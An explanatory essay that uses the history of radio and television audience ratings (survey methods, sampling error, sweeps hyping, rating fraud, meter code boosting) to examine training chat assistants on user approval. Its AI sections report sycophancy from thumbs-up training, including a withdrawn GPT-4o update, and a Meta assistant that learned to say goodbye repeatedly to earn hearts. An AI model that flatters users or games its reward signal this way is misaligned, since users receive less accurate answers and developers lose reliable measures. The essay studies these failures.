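# What the history of broadcast audience ratings shows about training chat assistants on user approval

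## What do audience ratings and thumbs-up signals measure?

Audience ratings are estimates of how many people tuned in to a radio or television programme. Research companies have compiled them in the United States since 1930 by questioning or metering a sample of homes. Broadcasters use them to decide which programmes to keep, and advertisers use them to decide what a minute of airtime is worth. Developers of chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT collect approval signals, which are records of whether a user liked an answer. Users give these signals by clicking a thumbs-up or a heart on an answer, or by picking the better of two answers. Developers use the signals to compare versions of an assistant, and sometimes to train it.

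### Rating, share and currency

A rating is the estimated percentage of all households or people in a population who were tuned to a programme. A share measures how the programme did against whatever else was on, as the percentage of those using radio or television at the time who were tuned to it. *Audience Ratings* (Beville, 1988) gives an example in which 60 of every 100 homes with a television have it on and 18 are tuned to one programme. The rating is 18, and the share is 18 divided by 60, or 30 per cent. Late at night, with only 10 of the 100 sets on, a programme that drew 6 of them would have a share of 60 per cent but a rating of 6.

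Advertisers pay to reach homes. In January 1984 about 83.8 million homes in the United States had television, so a rating of 20 represented nearly 17 million homes. Advertisers calculate the price per rating point by dividing a campaign's cost by the sum of the ratings for all its slots. In Beville's example, four commercials on programmes rated 6, 6, 8 and 12 total 32 points but reach only 20 per cent of homes, because some homes are counted more than once.

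Newspapers could show audited figures for the copies they distributed, and theatres had box office records, but early radio advertisers had no comparable record of their audience. In 1928 NBC paid for a survey of more than 17,000 households, which established how many families owned a radio but almost nothing about what they listened to. Listeners sent NBC a million letters in 1929 and two million in 1930, but many were answering on-air offers of free samples or signed photographs, so a large volume of mail might only reflect an attractive offer. The number of companies advertising on NBC still doubled to 200 in 1929, and Beville describes them as buying time on faith.

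Archibald Crossley, a market researcher, proposed a regular telephone survey of radio listening that advertisers would pay for. Their trade body, the Association of National Advertisers, endorsed the plan but declined to carry the financial risk. Interviewing began in 50 cities in March 1930, and each call covered the previous 24 hours of listening. Forty-nine advertisers subscribed in the first year, at $60 or $70 a month. The service did not admit the networks as subscribers until 1937. Ratings therefore began as a way for advertisers, who bought airtime, to check on the broadcasters who sold it. By the late 1980s the sellers were paying for most of the ratings, and advertisers and their agencies paid only about 15 per cent of the cost.

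Crossley's interviewers also asked people which programmes they preferred. But the two basic figures that ratings services have reported ever since, rating and share, measure only what people tuned in to.

Audience figures can set the price of advertising only if buyers and sellers both accept them. *Who Knows Who's on Top?* (Davidson, 1954), an article in *Collier's*, described a trade with at least six rating services, each using a different method. The comedian Red Buttons ranked 19th in the A. C. Nielsen Company's ratings and third in a competitor's, but his sponsor was unmoved when he pointed this out. The industry calls the one set of figures that buyers and sellers agree to trade on a currency. Nielsen's figures were the currency for national network television, almost unchallenged until the 1980s. Agreeing on a currency does not make it accurate, and Beville, who spent his working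 life with ratings, still called them "rough estimates by crude tools". Those estimates determined the price of advertising, performers' pay, the resale value of stations and the careers of the people who ran them.

### How developers train a chat assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage is pretraining. The result can continue almost any passage but has no settled habit of answering questions well, and developers add that habit afterwards. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual order of work, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the version behind ChatGPT. In outline:

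1. Developers gather example answers, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate them.
2. They choose reward signals, which are ways of scoring an answer. One signal may check whether the answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users are likely to enjoy it. Where a score depends on human opinion, developers often train a reward model: a second model that learns from a stock of human judgements how to score answers nobody has judged yet.
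3. They run reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. When the scores come from people, or from a reward model standing in for them, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
4. They test the result. Staff try it out and run it through standard questions and safety checks. Then comes an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and the developer compares how the two groups behave.

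An approval signal can be used at the second step, to train the assistant, or at the fourth, to decide whether to launch a new version. Meta has used one for both purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations with the company's assistant, a tenth of which ended in an answer that a user had marked with a heart. The model estimated the chance that a given answer would earn a heart. The researchers then trained the assistant on this estimate together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and varied how much weight the estimate carried. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version later produced among real users. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside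 other checks, to stop the release of a version that users would like less.

The pressure towards user approval is much greater in training than in launch decisions. Meta's training runs took about 10,000 steps, each of which nudged the assistant towards whatever scored well, while a launch decision is a single yes or no on a finished candidate. Launch decisions still add up, because a developer that always releases the better-liked of two versions is selecting for approval even if it never trains on thumbs-up data, much as a network selects for audience size when it renews one programme and cancels another. OpenAI used thumbs-up data both in training and in the launch decision for an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic.

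### Sycophancy and Goodhart's law

Sycophancy, in an assistant, means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or of their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, for answers that match a user's beliefs in preference to the truth. Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the assistant endorses a claim it should have corrected or at least qualified. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) mentions several behaviours that researchers measure: agreement with false statements, endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for a user's politics, and failure to question how a user has framed a problem. Two studies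 of sycophancy can therefore measure almost entirely different behaviours.

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation of why approval might lead to sycophancy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control something. The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, credits it to a 1996 work by Hoskin.

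*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) shows that the effect can occur without bad faith. If a measure M equals the goal G plus some error, choosing the candidate with the highest M favors both a high G and a large error. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, error accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the average candidate. Strong selection can also lead to conditions where the earlier relation between measure and goal no longer holds. People who know which measure is being used may also try to influence it.

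Reward models fail in the same way. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when developers train an assistant too hard against a reward model, the score keeps rising while people's real preference for the answers levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern by checking the trained model against a stronger reward model, which stood in for true preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of models that learn to write long, confident answers, which score well but are no more helpful than before.

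### Three failures

"The measure went bad" can describe quite different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A survey can sample people who don't represent the whole audience. Crossley's service surveyed listeners by telephone in the mid-1930s, when only 31 per cent of American families had one. On Meta's assistant, users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, mostly in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing. Such figures would be misleading even if nobody acted on them, so this problem is separate from Goodhart's law, and better sampling can fix it.

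People can also game the count by raising the number without improving what it stands for. Some broadcasters did this by hyping, which means putting on unusual programmes, contests or promotion only while the survey was running. Others rigged the survey by tampering with it directly. With assistants, this may happen without anyone intending it. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, since people tend to leave one as they sign off. The version of the assistant that Han and colleagues trained hardest on hearts used the word in 2.8 per cent of its replies, against 0.72 per cent for the version trained without them, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had given no sign of leaving. Nobody at Meta wanted this. Saying goodbye was an easy way to raise the score in training, and a larger sample of hearts would have led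 to the same behaviour.

A count can be honest and come from the right people but still measure the wrong thing, and this failure is the hardest to see. *Nielsen ratings* (Stuart, 2021) explains that Nielsen's early household meter recorded when a set was on and to which channel, but not who was watching. Davidson pointed out that the record would be the same whether fifteen children were gathered round the television or a housewife was busy in another room. He also reported that one sponsor with a top-rated show had seen its sales fall since 1951, while the low-rated Ray Bolger sold plenty of his sponsors' goods. These are anecdotes, and many things besides a programme affect sales, but they worried broadcasting executives.

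*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gave one model several sets of instructions and tested how well each version stayed accurate when a user kept pressing a different answer. The model was right 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, and 59.6 per cent of the time with no special instructions. About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get comments on their emails, and they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A developer who ranked the versions by user satisfaction would therefore have put the most accurate one last. However, the accuracy scores and the opinions come from different tasks, so the results do not prove that people prefer wrong answers to right ones.

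It is less clear how often approval and accuracy diverge. Naveed and Fain's participants thought no better of the versions instructed to flatter than of the model without that instruction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two answers, and found that the winner was the more agreeable answer in 28.4 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, with the rest tied. This is a fairly weak preference for agreement, but it can still matter when training reinforces it thousands of times.

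A rating measures exposure, meaning that a set was on or a person was in the room, whether or not anyone enjoyed the programme. A thumbs-up records a judgement, but only from users who feel like clicking, whereas a rating service chooses whom to ask. The closest equivalent to a thumbs-up in broadcasting is the fan letter, which advertisers found too crude a basis for buying airtime. Ratings and thumbs-ups are used in similar ways, since both help decide what the audience gets next. It is unclear whether we can learn anything from how selection by exposure changed programmes about how selection by approval will change answers.

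## Whom did ratings miss, and what did that change on air?

Rating services in the United States have used six main methods since 1930, and each counted some people more reliably than others. When a service changed its method, a station's rating could halve within a month even though people were listening much as before. Advertisers paid by the rating, so these errors cost some stations a good deal of money, and a few changed their programmes as a result.

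### From telephone calls to portable meters

Crossley's interviewers asked people what they had heard the day before. *Radio's Rulers* (Ramsburg, 2012) explains that this favoured famous and heavily promoted programmes, which people named whether or not they had listened. In 1934 Claude Hooper and his partner Montgomery Clark started a rival service. Its first subscribers were magazine publishers, who suspected that radio was exaggerating its audience. Hooper's interviewers asked whether people were listening "just now", so the answers did not depend on memory. He and Clark also accused Crossley of leaving many non-listeners out of his calculations. Their ratings were lower than Crossley's, but the two services ranked programmes in almost the same order. An advertiser could therefore have used either service to choose between two programmes, but would have reached different estimates of what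 a programme was worth.

Hooper's telephone interviewers also missed some listeners, because they couldn't ring people late at night or early in the morning, or reach anyone listening away from home. When a call went unanswered, they usually assumed that nobody was in. Beville describes a later study of television in which researchers let the telephone ring for longer, tried again a minute later and made more careful assumptions about the calls that failed. Their estimate of the share of homes using television rose from 52.4 to 56.8 per cent.

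Nielsen's household meter, the Audimeter, used first for radio and later for television, did not rely on anyone's memory. Clark and Hooper had turned down a similar device in 1936 because it could not show whether anyone was listening, and Hooper later attacked the Audimeter under the headline "They Have To Be Listening To Be Sold!" From 1960 Nielsen reported its television ratings as percentages of all American homes with a set, but it added the Mountain time zone to its sample only in 1964 and 1965, after Congress had investigated the ratings business.

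Advertisers wanted to know the age and sex of the audience, which a household meter could not record. In 1954 Nielsen began collecting this information from a separate panel of homes that kept diaries, and most local ratings for radio and television also came from diaries. Diary-keepers often wrote down what they usually watched, even on days when the station had shown something else. According to Beville, they left out a good deal of viewing in the early evening and late at night, and under-reported what children, teenagers and young men watched. Diaries also missed much of the audience for cable channels, because people hadn't yet learned the channel numbers and often stopped at a cable programme only briefly.

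In 1987 Nielsen and a British competitor, AGB, began national services based on people meters, which had a button for each member of a household to press when watching. This replaced the diary's problem with a new one, because people could forget the button. Nielsen's tests recorded much smaller audiences of children on Saturday mornings than the diaries had, and the company had no independent measure to show which was right. It offered children rewards, hired an expert in child psychology and asked parents to press the buttons for the youngest. Neither the television networks nor the advertising agencies were neutral judges of the new figures. The networks, which sold airtime, disliked the lower figures and helped to pay for another year of diaries. Most of the large agencies, which bought airtime, wanted to go ahead with the meters despite evidence that the new sample understated the audience.

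Arbitron, the main radio rating company, began replacing its diaries with a portable meter in 2007. The device is about the size of a pager and detects a code hidden in each station's broadcast. People don't have to remember what they heard or press a button, but they have to carry the meter from the time they get up until they go to bed. It also registers radio that the carrier is ignoring, as Arbitron's chief executive, Michael Skarzynski, confirmed at a congressional hearing in December 2009 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Will Arbitron's Personal People Meter Silence Minority Owned Radio Stations?*, 2010). If a station is playing in a lift, its measured audience includes everyone there who is carrying a meter.

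### Sampling error

Even a perfect meter in a randomly chosen set of homes gives a figure that is off by some amount. Suppose that a programme's true rating is 10 and the sample is 1,200 homes, about the size of Nielsen's national sample until 1983. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.0087,

or roughly 0.9 of a rating point. About 95 samples in every 100 fall within two standard errors of the truth, so a reported rating of 10 means something between 8 and 12. The sample size sits under a square root, which is why halving the error takes four times as many homes. With 4,800 homes, the range would narrow to between 9 and 11.

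The size of the population has almost no effect on a sample's precision, so it takes 1,200 homes to measure San Francisco as precisely as 1,200 homes measure the whole country. Few local services could afford that many, and in smaller cities they might use 300, which doubles the error. The error grows again when a service divides its sample by age and sex. If the sample includes 100 young women, a rating of 10 among them could easily reflect a true rating anywhere from 4 to 16.

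In Beville's example, a programme scores 21 in one survey of 500 diaries and 24 in the next. Chance alone could produce that apparent growth of a seventh. An advertiser who buys time on dozens of programmes can tolerate such errors because they tend to cancel out, but a station trying to sell a single morning show can't rely on that.

### People who did not take part

A larger sample does not correct the error caused by people who refuse to take part. Suppose half the chosen homes take part, and a programme's rating is 10 among them but would have been 6 among the homes that refuse. The true rating is 8. If the service quadruples its sample and the same proportion refuses, it will still report about 10, but with a smaller margin of error.

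Many people chosen for ratings samples refused to take part. By Beville's figures, RADAR, which measured network radio by telephoning the same people every day for a week, had the highest participation rate, at more than 70 per cent. The rate was about 60 per cent for Nielsen's national television service and about 50 per cent for diary services. Radio diaries averaged around 40 per cent and occasionally fell below 30.

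Low response distorted the ratings only to the extent that people who refused had different viewing habits from those who took part. Industry researchers tested for this with unusually persistent telephone surveys. One reached a response rate of nearly 94 per cent, and in another they called one home more than 30 times. They found that people who took part in ordinary surveys watched slightly more television than those who didn't, and slightly different programmes. Beville judged the effect on most ratings to be very small, so his evidence doesn't support the idea that low response made ratings worthless.

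He made an exception for Black and Hispanic audiences, who were less likely to take part and many of whom listened to stations that hardly anyone else did. A survey with too few Spanish-speaking homes would badly mismeasure the audience for a Spanish-language station while getting the audience for a network comedy nearly right. For such stations, non-response could matter much more than sampling error, because it pushed their ratings in the same direction in every survey. Users of Meta's assistant rarely click the heart, so it similarly matters whether the people who never click want something different.

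Rating services tried to correct the shortage by weighting, which means counting each Black or Hispanic home that responded as more than one. Weighting restores a group's share of the sample, but the people who responded may still differ from those who didn't. If mostly older people in a group return their diaries, weighting further inflates the ratings of their favourite stations. Arbitron and Nielsen therefore also paid reluctant groups more, made extra calls and printed diaries in Spanish. By the mid-1980s these efforts had brought response rates in Black and Hispanic homes close to those in other homes.

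### When the method changed and the audience did not

Independent television stations, which belonged to no network, generally got higher ratings when household meters replaced diaries in their cities. This was probably because people filling in a diary from memory recalled a network's big evening programme more readily than half an hour of an old film on another channel. Beville lists more accurate ratings for independents and cable networks among the advantages of meters.

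Nielsen faced a much bigger dispute in 2004, when it began introducing people meters for local television in the largest cities. Recorded audiences fell for several programmes popular with Black viewers. A campaign called Don't Count Us Out, backed by News Corporation, accused Nielsen of undercounting minorities. News Corporation's stations stood to lose money under the new figures. Diaries were known to miss cable viewing, so part of the fall may have corrected an older error. The Senate held hearings, but Nielsen went on replacing the diaries.

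Radio stations with Black and Hispanic audiences reported even larger falls under Arbitron's portable meter. Charles Warfield, whose company owned WBLS in New York, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the station's rating among adults aged 25 to 54 had stayed at 0.8 or 0.9 for seven straight quarters. It fell to 0.4 in September 2008, the meter's first month, and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 over the next year. Warfield said that neither the format nor the audience had changed. WGCI in Chicago fell from second place to twelfth. KLVE, a Spanish-language station in Los Angeles, lost 54 per cent of its rating between the first quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009.

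Ceril Shagrin ran research at Univision, which owned KLVE, and had spent 27 years at Nielsen. She blamed the way Arbitron chose its panel. Arbitron recruited mainly from homes with a landline and drew mobile-only homes from a separate sample, which it limited to between 10 and 15 per cent of the panel homes in each city. By Shagrin's figures, 25 per cent of Hispanic people, 21.4 per cent of Black people and 41.5 per cent of people aged 25 to 29 lived in mobile-only homes. The panels were also small. In Atlanta, she said, each Black panellist represented 10,000 other people.

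Panellists also had to remember to carry the meter. George Ivie headed the Media Rating Council, the industry's auditor, which had approved the meter's ratings in only two of 33 markets. He showed the committee that about 30 per cent of panellists aged 18 to 34 in Atlanta had produced no usable data on an average day in January 2009. Compliance fell in several cities during the year, and in almost every case young Black panellists complied less than the average for their age.

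The low figures for WBLS could have come from bad luck in the sample, even though they lasted more than a year. Panellists could carry the meter for as long as two years, whereas a diary lasted a week. If Arbitron happened to recruit too few WBLS listeners, the error would persist for months because many of the same people would still be on the panel.

Arbitron argued that the diaries had been wrong. Skarzynski described a Black man who wrote in his diary that he listened to two stations for eight hours a day. The meter showed that he also heard four or five others and listened for less time than he had thought. Eleanor Holmes Norton, who represented Washington in the House, pointed out that one man was not a sample and that she could "prove anything" by picking one person.

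Better support came from Alfred Liggins, the head of Radio One, which owned 52 stations aimed mainly at Black listeners. His stations' average ratings had dropped sharply, but he told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that he preferred the meter because diaries had favoured long-established, well-known stations. Skarzynski added that the conservative talk-show host Sean Hannity had lost 60 per cent of his rating in the switch from diaries to the meter. Exaggerated loyalty in the diaries can explain that loss, but a shortage of Black and Hispanic panellists can't.

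Both explanations are probably partly right. If diary-keepers overstated their loyalty, any station with devoted listeners would lose ratings under the meter, and a poor panel would further lower the ratings of stations whose listeners it missed. Shagrin said that minority stations had fallen significantly further than others, but this could also mean that their listeners had overstated their loyalty more in the diaries. Comparing Houston with New York could show which mattered more, because Arbitron had recruited its Houston panel by address and in person, and the auditor had approved the results. The diaries were mostly to blame if minority stations fell just as far in Houston as in New York, and the panels were if they fell much less.

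By the time of the hearing, Arbitron had settled legal actions over undercounting with the attorneys general of New York, New Jersey and Maryland, and it later settled with California. The New York and New Jersey agreements set minimum rates at which different groups of panellists had to carry the meter, some of them lower than Ivie's organisation wanted. The agreements did not establish how much of the fall had come from the panels and how much from the diaries.

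### The quarter-hour rule

A portable meter can record listening minute by minute, but radio's standard measure is the average audience over a quarter of an hour. Until 2025, Nielsen, which bought Arbitron in 2013, credited a station with a whole quarter-hour if a panellist listened to it for at least five minutes in that time, even if the minutes were not consecutive.

Under the rule, a station got credit for a full quarter-hour if someone listened for at least five minutes of it, and no credit otherwise. Someone who listened from 8:10 to 8:20 gave the station five minutes in each of two quarter-hours, so ten minutes counted as thirty. Someone who listened from 8:11 to 8:19 gave it only four minutes in each, so none of that listening counted. Programme directors commonly kept the music going across the quarter-hour marks and put the advertisements in between, hoping to hold people for five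 minutes on either side. A station could raise its measured audience by moving a break a few minutes, without changing the songs or the advertisements.

In January 2025 Nielsen cut the minimum listening time from five minutes to three in the cities where it used portable meters. The person who listened from 8:11 to 8:19 now counted for half an hour. Radio Ink's *3MQ at One* reports that average audiences in those cities were 14 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Nielsen expected no similar rise in 2026, because both years being compared would be under the new rule.

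Mike Stern, a radio consultant writing for Barrett Media after the first three months, thought the increase probably came from counting more listening rather than from more people tuning in. Still, Nielsen calculated that most advertising schedules would now deliver 15 per cent more impressions, and Stern hoped stations could charge more for them. He defended the lower minimum by comparing it with YouTube, which he said counted a view after 30 seconds. The lower minimum may be sensible, but Nielsen's customers also had a financial reason to welcome it.

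Some formats gained much more than others. Between the autumn of 2024 and the following winter, the average audience for classic rock rose by 15 per cent, while the formats with the biggest gains, contemporary Christian music and all-news, grew by as much as 43 per cent. The season or events in the news could explain part of this. But people often turn on a news station for only a few minutes to hear the headlines, and the old rule didn't count such short periods of listening.

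Stern advised stations to focus less on keeping people tuned in longer and more on bringing them back several times a day. If stations follow his advice, they will be changing what they air because Nielsen lowered a threshold by two minutes.

### Did programmes change?

Radio One changed its programmes to suit the portable meter. Liggins told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the company had adjusted its music, promotions and advertising breaks, and had regained most of its earlier positions in the rankings without changing any station's format. KJLH, a Los Angeles station owned by the singer Stevie Wonder, also responded to the meter. It added Steve Harvey's morning show in August 2009 after its programme director had studied the meter's figures. Its share of morning listeners aged 18 to 34 rose by 60 per cent between September and October, but a single month's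 change in a small group of panellists is weak evidence that the new show worked.

Univision refused to do the same. Shagrin said the company would not change its programmes until the panel represented its listeners, because otherwise it would be designing shows for whoever happened to be carrying a meter. Univision was large enough to wait, but Warfield warned that small owners were under pressure to stop serving minority audiences and switch to a more general format.

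Many people in radio also blame the meter for the decline of smooth jazz, a soft, mostly instrumental format that offices often left on all day. WNUA in Chicago and KKSF in San Francisco both dropped it in 2009, within a year of the meter's arrival. A diary-keeper could credit such a station with a whole working day, while the meter counted only the time within earshot. Quiet music may also have carried the meter's hidden code poorly, and some stations later bought signal processors to make the code easier to detect. But the format's listeners were also getting older, and the recession had severely cut radio advertising. WNUA switched to Spanish-language programmes, whose audience Arbitron's critics said the meter undercounted, so its owners can't have been thinking only of the meter.

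In 1971 CBS dropped the rural comedies *The Beverly Hillbillies*, *Green Acres* and *Mayberry R.F.D.* and the rural variety show *Hee Haw* because advertisers had begun to pay more for young adults in cities. Nielsen had counted these programmes' viewers, but many of them were older or lived in the countryside. *Mayberry R.F.D.* and *Hee Haw* were still among the twenty highest-rated programmes in the country. As buyers gave more weight to the diary figures on age and sex, a large household rating was no longer enough to save a programme.

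A new federal rule also reduced the evening hours that the networks could fill from the autumn of 1971, so all three had to cancel programmes. The rule explains how many programmes CBS dropped that year better than it explains why CBS dropped *Mayberry R.F.D.* and *Hee Haw* and kept others with smaller audiences.

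## How did broadcasters game the ratings?

A rating depends on who is watching during the survey, which homes are in the sample, whether the meter detects the programme and how the service averages the results. Broadcasters have influenced all four, sometimes openly.

### Special programmes in survey weeks

In the mid-1980s, rating services surveyed most American television markets only during the sweeps, which came four times a year and lasted about four weeks each. Stations used the results to sell advertising for months afterwards. If a station's evening programmes usually had a rating of 8, and a run of popular films lifted them to 10 during a sweep, an advertiser who bought time over the next two months at a fixed price per rating point would pay for 10 points and get 8. Each point would cost 25 per cent more than it should. This could happen even if the viewing diaries were accurate,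 because they covered only the unusual weeks of the sweep.

Networks had much less to gain from hyping, because Nielsen measured their national audiences all year and advertisers could see how many people watched in an ordinary week. But networks needed to keep their affiliates happy, and these local stations depended on the sweeps. According to Beville, networks saved some of their best films, specials and miniseries for those weeks, while the affiliates added provocative news series of their own. Most radio stations kept to one format all day, so they had fewer programmes to swap. Instead, they brought in recording stars and gave away cars, cash and holidays.

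In July 1965 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, issued guidelines on what broadcasters could claim based on surveys. It classed giveaways and special programmes as hyping when they were "designed to increase audiences only during the survey period". A station could therefore give away a car every month as ordinary promotion, but holding the same contest only during the sweeps would be hyping. The definition also depends on the station's intent, which is hard to prove. According to Beville, federal regulators had largely lost interest by the 1980s.

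Beville doubted that hyping did much for any one station. If every station in a city shows its best films in the same week, more people may watch television and all the ratings may rise, but each station's share may barely change. Buyers also knew about the sweeps and discounted figures that looked inflated. He does not estimate the size of either effect. But a station that did nothing while its rivals hyped would lose share, so each had a reason to join in even if they gained little as a group.

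Some radio stations also urged their listeners on air to fill in their diaries and post them. This can raise a station's rating even if nobody listens more. Suppose 10 per cent of the people who receive diaries are fans of one station. If fans and others return their diaries at the same rate of 40 per cent, fans make up 10 per cent of the returns. If the announcements raise the fans' rate to 60 per cent and nobody else's changes, that share rises to about 14 per cent.

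### Tampering with the sample

The producers of rigged quiz shows in the 1950s deceived viewers to attract a larger audience. Someone rigging a ratings survey, by contrast, only needs to influence the few homes it measures.

The most ambitious attempt to rig the ratings that Beville records was by Rex Sparger, who had studied the weaknesses of Nielsen's meters as an investigator for the House committee's inquiry into rating services in the early 1960s. He later obtained the identities of 58 metered homes in Ohio and Pennsylvania, either by following Nielsen's servicemen on their rounds or by stealing lists from their unlocked cars. He then approached Charles Lowe, the producer of a CBS special starring Lowe's wife, Carol Channing. Lowe apparently agreed to send each home a questionnaire that required people to watch the whole programme, which aired on 18 February 1966. Each questionnaire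 came with $3 and a promise of $5 more on its return.

Nielsen's national sample was then about 1,200 homes. If a fifth of the 58 homes would have watched anyway and the money persuaded the rest, the programme would have gained 46 homes, or nearly 4 rating points. Bribing all 58 homes at $8 each would have cost $464.

Nielsen's security checks quickly exposed the scheme, and the company left the 58 homes out of that evening's ratings. In March it sued Sparger for $15 million. The next day he told an Oklahoma newspaper that he had rigged the ratings of four network shows, and he later said he was gathering material for a book called *How to Rig the Ratings for Fun and Profit*. In September he signed a court order admitting that he had tried to distort the Channing ratings for money. He now said his other attempts had failed because he had the wrong names. Nielsen dropped its claim for punitive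 damages in return, so his later claim is weak evidence that those attempts failed.

Other American cases were small. A post office employee in Memphis opened envelopes containing Arbitron diaries and offered the diaries to a local disc jockey. Station staff who received diaries by accident sometimes filled them with entries for their own station.

Beville thought rigging was rare because it was hard to make money from it. A false rating is worth something only to a producer or a broadcaster, so anyone with a scheme has to find one who will pay, and the buyer risks far more than a few rating points are worth. Stations also threatened to dismiss employees who took part in surveys. The argument is reasonable, but Beville could count only the attempts that were discovered, and a successful one might never be.

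#### Paid homes in India

Allegations in India suggest buyers may be easier to find than Beville supposed. The Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), an industry body, supplies the country's television ratings from a panel of homes with people meters.

In 2020 the Mumbai police alleged that several channels had bribed panel homes to watch them. The police accused 22 people, including Arnab Goswami, the editor-in-chief of the news channel Republic TV. Two years later the Enforcement Directorate, a federal agency that investigates financial crime, found no evidence against Republic TV and described the police's forensic report as superficial. But Newslaundry's *2020 TRP scam case* (2024) reports that the agency did acknowledge instances of manipulation. It named 16 other people and alleged a wider conspiracy to pay panel homes to watch certain channels. (TRP, for television rating point,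 is the usual Indian term for a rating.)

In March 2024 a Mumbai court allowed the police to withdraw their case. According to Bar and Bench's *Mumbai Court allows Police to withdraw TRP Scam case against Arnab Goswami*, the prosecutor said continuing might not lead to a conviction and would waste the court's time. Free Press Journal's *TRP Manipulation Case Withdrawn; Metropolitan Magistrate Accepts Prosecution's Plea* reports that most of the witnesses had said the police took their statements under threat. The withdrawal cleared the accused of the police charges, but it did not settle whether anyone else had paid the homes.

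Small channels have the most to gain from such payments. In a panel of 80,000 homes, a channel with a rating of 0.1 has 80 homes tuned to it, so twenty more paid homes would raise its rating by a quarter. The same twenty homes would raise the rating of a programme rated 10 by only 0.25 per cent.

In November 2025 a Malayalam-language news channel in Kerala alleged that an employee of BARC, the rating service, had helped manipulate the ratings, and BARC hired an outside firm for a forensic audit, according to Storyboard18's *Kerala TRP case* (2025). MediaNews4U's *Kerala’s TRP Scandal* (2025) describes the central accusation as the illicit sharing of sensitive data between the employee and a channel owner. Police opened a case against a BARC manager and the promoter of a competing channel, which does not establish that the accusation is true. Gulf Today's *Malayalam TV channel, official booked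 for rating manipulation* (2025) notes that the complaint came from their rival.

The Indian Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *TV Ratings Policy 2026* (2026), issued in March, requires a rating agency to meter at least 80,000 homes, replace a quarter of them every year and discard data from homes with unusual viewing habits. The agency must also install 10 per cent more meters than it needs and choose at random which homes to count. The random choice offers little protection against bribery, because a bribed home would still be counted about ten times in eleven. The check for unusual viewing should catch a television left on one channel all day, but would probably miss a family paid to watch an extra half-hour.

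The policy also excludes viewing that comes from landing pages. A landing page is the channel that appears when someone switches on a set-top box, so a broadcaster that secures this position can reach people who have not yet chosen what to watch. The broadcaster doesn't need to bribe anyone, and the meter correctly records what is on the screen.

In May the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting (2026) relaxed several of the requirements. It dropped a planned increase to 120,000 homes and reduced the minimum proportion of independent directors from half to 33 per cent. In July it ordered BARC to stop publishing ratings until it registered under the new policy (Business Standard, *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back*, 2026). Business Standard's *India may get multiple TV ratings agencies* (2026) reported at the end of September that ratings had been unavailable since July and that two other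 companies had applied to provide them. The ministry was still considering the matter on 1 October (Hindustan Times, *BARC ratings suspension*, 2026).

### Making the code louder

A portable meter credits a radio station only if it detects the code in the station's sound. The code consists of short bursts of tone that an encoder hides beneath louder parts of the programme. NAB Pilot, the technology arm of the American broadcasters' trade association, explains that popular music offers plenty of places to hide them, while speech offers fewer. When there isn't enough cover, the encoder may cut a burst short, and the meter is then more likely to miss it, especially in a noisy room. A talk station's ratings could therefore undercount its listeners.

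In 2015, 25-Seven Systems formally introduced Voltair, a $15,000 processor that recalculated how much tone a programme could conceal and adjusted the strength of the code to match. Stations could choose a setting from 0 to 24, and the company suggested starting at 6 and experimenting. A higher setting made the code easier to detect but more likely to be audible. A station could switch settings during a ratings period and compare the results when Nielsen's figures arrived.

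That autumn Nielsen announced a stronger code. Arun Ramaswamy, its chief engineer, told broadcasters that every client would get the same benefit "without any user controls". With Voltair, by contrast, a station that bought the processor could gain on a competitor that had not, even if nobody changed stations. Radio World's *Radio Show* reports that Geoff Steadman, the president of 25-Seven, was watching from the back of the room and said Nielsen's new code "kind of sounds like a Voltair".

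Nielsen had tested the stronger code at 19 stations in Washington and Baltimore. The average quarter-hour audience measured with it was 15 per cent higher than with the old code. The stations broadcast both codes at once, so the difference could not have come from people listening more.

The national figures fit this result closely. Ramaswamy and Kelly (2016) report in *Audio’s Growing Ratings and Enhanced Encoding* that the average audience in cities with portable meters rose by 13 per cent in a year. By then, stations accounting for about 80 per cent of measured listening had adopted the new code. If their audiences rose by 15 per cent and those of other stations stayed the same, the total would rise by 12 per cent. The new code can therefore explain nearly all of the increase, leaving little to attribute to a revival in radio.

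It is still uncertain whether the extra people were really listening. If the old code was too weak in noisy places, meters could have failed to detect a station that people were listening to. Spoken-word stations gained more than average, as expected if speech had been carrying the code badly. But so did Spanish-language, urban and adult contemporary stations, and a problem with speech doesn't obviously explain those gains.

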